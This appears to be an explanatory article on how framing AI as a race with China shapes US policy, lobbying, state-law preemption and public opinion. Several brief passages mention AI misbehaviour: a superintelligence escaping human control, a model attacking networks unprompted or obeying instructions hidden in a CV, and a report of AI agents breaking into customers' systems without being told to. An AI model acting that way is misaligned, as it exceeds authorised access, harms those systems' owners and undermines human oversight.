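# National strategic advantage as a frame for AI policy, and its effect on AI safety and responsible-AI institutions

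## What does it mean to treat AI as a national strategic advantage?

Many governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, as their predecessors treated oil. Officials often describe its development as a race, especially between the United States and China. A government that believes it is racing has a reason to see every safety test and new rule as lost time. Yet several of the same governments have founded bodies that test advanced AI for dangers, and armed forces have written principles for using it responsibly. Researchers disagree about whether talk of a race takes resources from this work or helps to fund it, partly because they differ over the evidence and partly because people use words such as "race", "advantage", "security" and "safety" in different senses.

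### The talk, the race and the prize

The sentence "we are in an AI race with China" mixes a way of speaking, a pattern of behaviour and a supposed reward. Race framing, the way of speaking, describes AI development as a contest between states in which the main goal is to be first or ahead. In an actual race, each state speeds up because the other does. The supposed reward is strategic advantage, meaning a lead in a technology that gives a state military, economic or political power over its rivals. Any of these can exist without the others. Politicians can talk of a race when the supposed rival isn't racing, and two states can race for an advantage that turns out to be worth little. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) made an early distinction between the talk and the behaviour, and treated each as a separate source of risk.

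The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and wrote in it that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Yet the plan has little to do with China, the rival in that race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank wary of Beijing, complained that it mentions the country only twice.

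In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to the most powerful forms of AI, even though a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Even if they are right, talk of a race can bring one about. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One state invests to protect itself. Its rival cannot tell whether the investment is defensive, so it invests as well, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

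"The race" is also several contests. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, listed competition for research talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses, each with its own competitors. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) adds a plausible reason why people merge them. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and their competition for market share is close to zero-sum, so observers project it onto the two states. But a Chinese company can take customers from an American one without making the United States less secure.

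### When a lead is strategic, and when it would be decisive

Officials call a great many things strategic. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to pin the word down with a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the gap between what the nation needs and what firms or military branches would do about the asset if left alone. Nationalization here means how far the gains and losses stay within one country at the expense of others, not state ownership. Because the factors are multiplied, a very low score on any one sharply lowers the product. Basic medical research is important and firms underfund it, but its benefits spread to rivals, so it scores low. Even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already give them all the attention they need.

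Ding and Dafoe describe several ways an asset can come to need the state's attention. Some assets have such high barriers to entry that latecomers struggle to catch up. Chinese firms, for example, still trailed the top makers of aircraft engines despite government support. Others, such as railways in the nineteenth century, benefit the whole economy, but their builders capture only part of the gain. Still others have few substitutes and a supply that an enemy can cut, as Britain cut Germany's imports of Chilean nitrates, an ingredient of explosives, in the First World War. Ding and Dafoe put computer chips in this last group. Export controls, which are legal limits on supplying chips, software or model access to foreign countries or persons, exploit this kind of dependency. However, Ding and Dafoe note that the US system has traditionally used a narrower idea of what is strategic, based on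 military users and uses.

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that analysts agree so little on which statistics matter for strategic advantage that someone can support any story about who is ahead by choosing the right ones.

A decisive strategic advantage is a much greater lead, large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. The argument that AI could confer one usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general.) Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems could become good enough to help design their successors, which would be better still at designing the next ones, so that progress speeds up in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A country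 with a modest head start might then get far ahead. It might use the lead to locate its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that nothing gets through, and so remove their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. International relations would pass "from anarchy to hierarchy", anarchy being the scholars' term for a world with no authority above states. Rendall and colleagues add that if the superintelligence escaped human control, it would be at the top of the hierarchy instead of any state.

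Sceptics dispute different steps in this argument. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would compound for long, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would run short. They also note that ideas spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. This one case does not show what would happen after an intelligence explosion, when four months might be a very long time.

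They point out that military competition has no end point, so a state could make its lead last only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Few politicians who speak of winning the race say they mean this. Those who mean something milder are talking about ordinary strategic advantage, which is worth having but which a rival can later win back.

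### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how an issue moves out of ordinary politics. They called the process securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises the steps. A speaker with some authority declares that something valued, often the state, faces a threat to its existence, and demands emergency measures that normal rules would not allow. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, then accepts or rejects the claim. Until it accepts, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* places issues on a scale, from those outside public debate, through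 those on the normal political agenda, to those treated as existential threats.

Securitisation theory describes how people are persuaded that something is a threat, and leaves open whether the threat is real. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet after September 2001 governments treated terrorism as the emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitisation shows only that the portrayal convinced people.

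The campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in the United States has most of the elements of securitization. Industry representatives did much of the speaking. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The campaign sought to protect America's position against a rival power, and the measure would have taken from the states, for a decade, a power they ordinarily have. Congress was the audience that counted, so whatever the advertisements achieved with the public, the campaign was only an attempt at securitization until Congress agreed. The fit is imperfect because a lobbyist lacks a minister's authority, and a moratorium that Congress passed by an ordinary vote would remain within normal procedure. *High vs. Low AGI*,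 a 2025 paper on the geopolitics of AI, interprets US visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful case and attributes the success to an audience that already saw China as a threat.

AI can be securitised without being framed as a race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed twenty-five American texts from government agencies, technical organisations and the press. They found that officials sometimes used the language of threat, naming an adversary and calling for urgent, exceptional action, and sometimes the language of risk, looking for causes of harm and proposing monitoring and precautions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. The technical organisations tended to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. A warning that AI may escape human control is also a claim about survival, but it involves no enemy state, and the natural response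 is cooperation. Twenty-five texts are too few to show which kind of language produces which policy, but they do show that people who call AI a security issue can make nearly opposite proposals.

The practice is not limited to the United States. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The founders of securitization theory generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, but some critics argue that climate change is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment. People who fear catastrophe from AI can make the same argument.

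### Why "arms race" fits AI badly

Journalists and officials often go further and speak of an AI arms race, a phrase scholars mostly resist. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds broad agreement that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, although military applications of AI could be the subject of one. This agreement is significant because these writers consider the nuclear comparison worth making.

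Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than a missile or a tank. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the economists' definition. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads into many different uses across many industries, and produces its full benefits only when other technologies change around it. Electricity meets this definition, but the screw does not, because it does only one job even though every industry uses it. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came once they had rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

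Ding and Dafoe conclude from military history that advantage in a general-purpose technology goes to the country that can spread it through its industry and forces, and that this takes decades. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. Ten years later, at Tannenberg, the Germans intercepted Russian marching orders sent by radio and took 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies there had only twenty-five telephones. Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's shortage of civilian electrical firms and engineers. To check that general backwardness was not the whole explanation, they looked at submarines, a narrow technology, and found that Russia was much closer to Britain in that field. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio, partly because captains disliked taking orders from shore.

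Ding and Dafoe admit that one historical case proves little and that electricity had nothing like AI's autonomy. They suggested in 2021 that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The comparison with electricity is weakest where the argument for decisive advantage is strongest. Electricity could not improve its own technology, whereas AI coding agents already do a crucial share of AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues observe. But better AI would not obviously overcome military officers' dislike of new equipment. Anyone choosing between the two views has to judge whether AI will speed up its own adoption as well as its development.

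States can still race over particular military uses. In the CNAS analysis, Paul Scharre warns that fear of being second could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, which was too little to suggest an arms race. He said the real contest was over which military could adopt the technology.

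The nuclear analogy has further limits. Hatz notes that software is harder to detect and count than fissile material, that private companies lead AI development where governments led nuclear development, and that no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* adds that nuclear deterrence works because each side can strike back. If the first state to reach AGI gained a lasting monopoly, its rival could not strike back, so both would be tempted to launch an unsafe system early. This objection depends on the disputed premise that the first state would gain a decisive advantage. Hatz still defends the comparison for more modest purposes, as a source of terms for discussing deterrence and stability and of warnings from history. One such warning is the failure of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy,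 which Moscow saw as an attempt to make US dominance permanent.

### Safety, security and responsible AI

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. AI security, in its most common technical sense, means protecting AI systems from adversaries who would steal, sabotage or manipulate them. Usage of the term is still unsettled, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists clarifying it as a priority. Responsible AI covers rules and practices meant to keep AI use lawful, fair, reliable and accountable, and armed forces also use the phrase for their own AI principles.

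A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might help users break into computer networks and also mark down older job applicants when employers use it to sort CVs. A safety researcher would ask how much more damage an amateur hacker could do with the model than without it, and whether it might attack a network that nobody had told it to attack. A security specialist would ask whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model and remove its safeguards, or whether an applicant could get a high score by hiding instructions in a CV. Someone working on responsible AI would compare its scores for equally qualified people of different ages, check them against employment law, and find out who is responsible for a wrongful rejection. The model could pass any one of these examinations and fail the others. A national security official has an obvious reason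 to fund the hacking tests and protect the model from theft, but much less reason to care about the applicants.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. When institutes from different countries meet, the shared word "safety" may mislead them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured how often other terms appear within fifteen words of it in official texts from 2023 to 2025, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always together. The most strongly associated term was "health" in European Union texts (0.517), "robustness" in American texts (0.383) and "stability" in Chinese texts (0.242). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a malfunctioning model, a foreign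 attack or unrest at home. Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. Word proximity is thin evidence for that conclusion, and the American texts include President Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded.

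## How did beating China become a standard argument in US AI policy, and do voters accept it?

Americans began to worry about losing an AI race to China in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed at once. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the argument from there. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the contest might matter as much as the space race or more. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

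### From a commission to chip controls

The argument gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The commission warned that the United States was not ready for the competition. It called for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

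Some people around the commission then went into government. *Wired* magazine, which Transformer cites, traced the key work on export controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

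In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the policy came before most of the public had any reason to think about AI. After ChatGPT, senior officials grew more worried about AGI. Some came to believe that it was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

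Biden still favored rules at home despite the race with China. The title of his October 2024 national security memorandum included both advancing American "leadership" in AI and fostering the technology's "safety, security, and trustworthiness". The two aims fit together reasonably well if the chip controls work, because slowing China down leaves the United States room for some caution of its own.

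### Opposite policies from one premise

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. On the same day, DeepSeek released R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks used R1 to argue for fewer rules, though someone who favoured containing China could have used it to argue for tighter chip controls.

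The two camps agree that America must beat China but disagree about what counts as winning. One believes that reaching AGI first would bring lasting dominance, so it sees every advanced chip sold to China as a danger. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that view and saw a contest for market share instead. Sriram Krishnan, quoted in Transformer, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, the United States wins by exporting its chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

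The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the second view. It called for removing regulatory barriers, approving AI infrastructure faster, buying more AI for the government (above all for the Pentagon) and pressing states not to regulate. The aim of beating China therefore settles very little by itself, because the policies that follow from it depend mostly on where people believe the race ends.

Leading AI companies challenged the argument in autumn 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but blamed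 the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that a day later he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

On 29 September Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. The same day, he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that was to include internal and external reviews of their systems (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He told the same audience that he did not want to govern AI jointly with China's leader, Xi Jinping, because that would make it harder for American companies to outdo Chinese ones (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Yet five days earlier, Roytburg (2026) had reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments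 had just held their first dialogue on AI.

In early November Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions, although it does regulate AI. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) described this as some movement from his earlier preference for letting companies police themselves. Then on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

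Days before that speech, Trump's Commerce Department had issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and other countries. This was the kind of containment Biden had practised. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) connects the rule with the fall of Jensen Huang, who had led the chipmaker Nvidia and done much to shape the White House's approach to China. An alleged espionage scandal around Huang had emboldened members of Congress who wanted stricter controls. The contrast between Biden containing China and Trump selling to it therefore holds for 2025 but only partly for late 2026.

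Trump's tone changed more than his position on domestic rules. He accepted that some safeguards were needed but made them conditional on keeping the lead over China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued the same way, saying that he wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but that losing the edge over China "would be a national security threat". Two weeks later he rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we'll lose the race to China". Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, drew the opposite conclusion from the same warnings and called for action to slow development. None of the three said which safeguards would be compatible with staying ahead, which a legislator would need to know.

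### What people have used the argument to ask for

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument about beating China to discourage regulation in 2018. The Senate had called him to testify after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

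Defence suppliers used the China argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI received a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies gained from the alarm, although these figures don't show how much of the spending would have happened anyway.

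The argument reached state politics in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians, through a website it paid for, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size rather than their use, so the veto is poor evidence that the China argument persuaded him.

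OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Action Plan show how broadly the argument can be used. Transformer counts more than thirty mentions of China in the document, with at least one in support of each proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data, although the copyright dispute is mostly between American technology companies and American authors. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, described the method: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

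The newest groups to use the China argument are super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs and also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive has said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

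Companies' positions on beating China tend to match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls "misguided", while Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese model makers, wants the controls tightened. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake and that America needed a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

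None of this shows that the speakers are insincere. Aschenbrenner may simply have bet on what he believed. Transformer itself grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Matheny was studying catastrophic risks long before anyone could make much money from AI. Acting against one's own interests is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei's warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first suits the interests of an American AI company, but in September 2026 he also asked the leading companies, presumably including his own, to slow down. A cynic could answer that a company near the front loses little if everyone slows together. Motives are hard to establish this way, and a self-interested person can still be right about China.

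The article also comes from people with a stake in the debate, which it discloses. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose concern with global catastrophes gives it reason to welcome a case against deregulation. The foundation also supports the journalism centre where the article's author works. The author based much of the article on a forthcoming paper written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a known critic of the race framing. But the article also lists Coefficient Giving among the forces behind Biden's chip controls, because the foundation funded work at CSET and the research organisation RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Readers can check the testimony, advertisements and contracts the article cites. Its larger claim, that the industry persuaded Washington to see AI as a race with China, is harder to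 establish, because Schmidt's commission and Biden's advisers had their own strategic reasons for taking that view.

### The attempt to override state laws

The campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws relied heavily on arguments about China. It failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from a budget bill. The administration then sought a similar result without a new statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission,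 which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws by implication.

As of late November 2026, none of these measures had become a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state law without Congress, and no court had yet tested the commission's theory. Pressure may still work without a ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. It is hard to tell from this sequence alone whether Colorado's legislators feared the lawsuits or had come to dislike their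 own law.

Congress has meanwhile moved towards a deal in which federal oversight would replace some state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the first version, a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Preemption means federal law overriding state law. July's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to publish risk information, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not add new obligations for developers in those three areas, but they would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for the people and businesses that use AI.

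Obernolte said that his bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and also "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Others cite the same goal as a reason to oppose audits, but he uses it to promote a bill that requires them. In November Trahan asked for a further change, so that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. That would reverse much of what the original moratorium was meant to do. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the bill's fate may depend on who decides which state laws count as stricter. In the Senate, bipartisan talks on AI regulation had stalled by September, though Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to resume them after the midterm elections.

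### What senators heard

Speeches and advertisements show what people asked for, but not whether legislators came to think in the same terms. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for signs that they had in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority. Twenty-one people testified over about fifteen hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then went through the testimony a few lines at a time, grouping statements into themes and writing memos on the assumptions about AI that speakers seemed to share.

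She found three assumptions. Witnesses and senators assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits and that its development was inevitable. The third assumption, which she calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies build technology that reflects American values and interests, so the country should regulate them lightly. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators to weigh national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforced Communist Party values. He wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

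Some of this was a different argument from the one about losing a race. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects faked media, warned the senators against adopting "the Chinese model approach" to regulation. He objected that strict state control is un-American, regardless of which country is ahead. Both arguments support the same light rules, but evidence that China is behind would weaken only the one about the race.

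Leach shows that industry witnesses and senators used similar language. She can't show that the senators got it from the witnesses, because she had no record of what the senators believed beforehand. She also illustrates her themes with selected quotations and doesn't count how often each theme occurred. She says that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists twenty-one, several of them academics with past or present industry ties. Her conclusion that such talk "works to foreclose opportunities for critique" seems too strong for at least one of her examples, because a senator can accept that AI is inevitable and still want to regulate it strictly. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, told witnesses that he did not think a pause in AI development was "going to happen", but in the same year he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that companies should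 need a licence to develop advanced models.

### Do voters accept it?

Politicians who use the China argument ask voters to believe that the United States must lead in AI and that strict rules must therefore wait. Polls show wide support for US leadership in AI but much less for delaying strict rules to achieve it.

In spring 2025, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked a nationally representative panel of 2,000 people how important it was for the US to lead the world in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% answered 6 or more and 37% chose 10. Asked how concerned they were about China leading in AI, 72% answered 6 or more and 38% chose 10. RAND concluded that the public gave a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a competition the country must win.

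Respondents who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were hardly more worried about China. RAND infers that many people want the US to lead because of the opportunities the technology offers, and that unease about a Chinese lead comes from feelings about China in general. If so, a fair number of those high scores have little to do with a race against China.

A year later, in June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Opinion may have changed in that year, but the gap between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% does not show it, because the two surveys counted support differently. RAND included everyone above the middle of a number scale, while Pew's 43% excludes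 those who chose "somewhat". Including them brings Pew's figure to 77%. Campaigners on either side could therefore mislead people by accurately quoting only one of the surveys.

Opinion in Pew's survey also varied widely by party and age. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 54% thought leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The figure was 56% for people aged 65 and over but only 26% for those under 30, 36% of whom called it not too or not at all important.

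Trump wants to defend a US lead in AI that most Americans do not think exists. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said they were equal, and the rest were mostly unsure. Even Republicans put China ahead, by 30% to 17%. Voters who think the US is already behind might be more willing to give up rules to catch up, or they might wonder what light rules have achieved. Pew's questions do not distinguish between these reactions.

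#### Wanting the lead and the rules

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried to change people's opinions in an experiment described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report on American attitudes to AI. They told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

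Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only -0.05, so someone's view of one barely predicted their view of the other. The nationalist article and the appeal to common humanity barely changed people's views. Only the article about the risks of an arms race had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27% and made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives.

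The result suggests that one more patriotic appeal has little effect, but it does not show that race framing has none. There was no group that was new to the framing, because even the respondents who read no article had already heard about the arms race. The experiment also concerned military spending and cooperation, while most lobbying since 2018 has concerned domestic regulation.

Still, the weak correlation helps to explain how people can want both leadership and strict rules. A survey question about leadership alone doesn't mention any tradeoff with safety, so a respondent can consistently support both. "Leadership" is also vague enough to include leading in safety. Many people may also doubt that they have to choose. American aircraft are heavily regulated and still exported all over the world, and a voter might expect AI to work the same way. Obernolte's case for the FRONTIER Act rests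 on much the same expectation.

Pollsters can make voters choose between stricter AI rules and a lead over China by stating the trade-off in the question. The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters such a question in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 poll by the same company, majorities in every political group wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies somewhat less competitive. Most voters in that poll also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

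The Change Research poll is the most direct evidence that voters reject the argument as politicians use it, but it has limits. The question presented losing the lead only as a possibility, and "stricter rules" sound attractive until someone specifies what they would forbid. The poll also did not compare voters who heard the warning about China with voters who did not, so it cannot show how much the warning reduces support. An experiment that tested this would be cheap to run and more useful than another survey on whether leadership matters.

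Sponsors can also affect results, mostly through their choice of questions. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which AI safeguards and copyright protection had more support than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI, commissioned the poll, which probably explains why copyright was included. But the finding about safeguards agrees with polls from organisations that have less at stake. In September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. That poll took place just after news that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into customers' systems without being told to, and opinion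 may have been unusually anxious that week.

#### When nobody mentions China

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, to show which features sway the choice. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, relied on government or technology companies, and worked at the national or international level. Respondents never had to say outright whether they valued safety, so they had less opportunity to give the answer that sounds good.

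People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. The preference was especially strong in the United States, Britain and Germany. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the difference was too small for the researchers to rule out chance. The preference also held for proposals about AI in warfare, where one might expect fear of a rival to matter most. However, the proposals contrasted safety with innovation in general, not with falling behind China, so Lundgren and Tallberg tested a milder trade-off than the one politicians describe.

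Americans showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while people in the other five countries favoured international regulation. Rivalry may therefore affect American and Chinese attitudes toward cooperation more than their attitudes toward safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg also made what they call an exploratory comparison of social groups across the seven countries. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. Most of the officials, executives and lobbyists who argue about AI in Washington belong to that group, which may be one reason the China argument has been more persuasive there than with voters.

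## What is the case for treating AI as a contest to be won?

Lobbyists and politicians usually compress the argument about China into a sentence. People who defend it at length rely on five premises:

1. Advanced AI will give great military and economic power to the states that have it.
2. Rival states will build it whatever any one state does.
3. Some of those rivals would use a lead in ways much worse for the rest of the world.
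4. A state can gain a lead and keep it.
5. A lead buys time to make AI safe.

The first two premises together show only that a country cannot stop the technology by abstaining from it. The third gives the country a reason to care who leads, and to stop selling chips to the governments it fears most. It has a reason to try to lead only if a lead is attainable, which is the fourth premise. The fifth, that a country in the lead could be more careful, matters most to people who fear losing control of AI more than they fear China. Without it, they could accept the other four and still want everybody to slow down.

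Few defenders hold all five premises in the same form, and they disagree about strategy as a result.

### Getting there first

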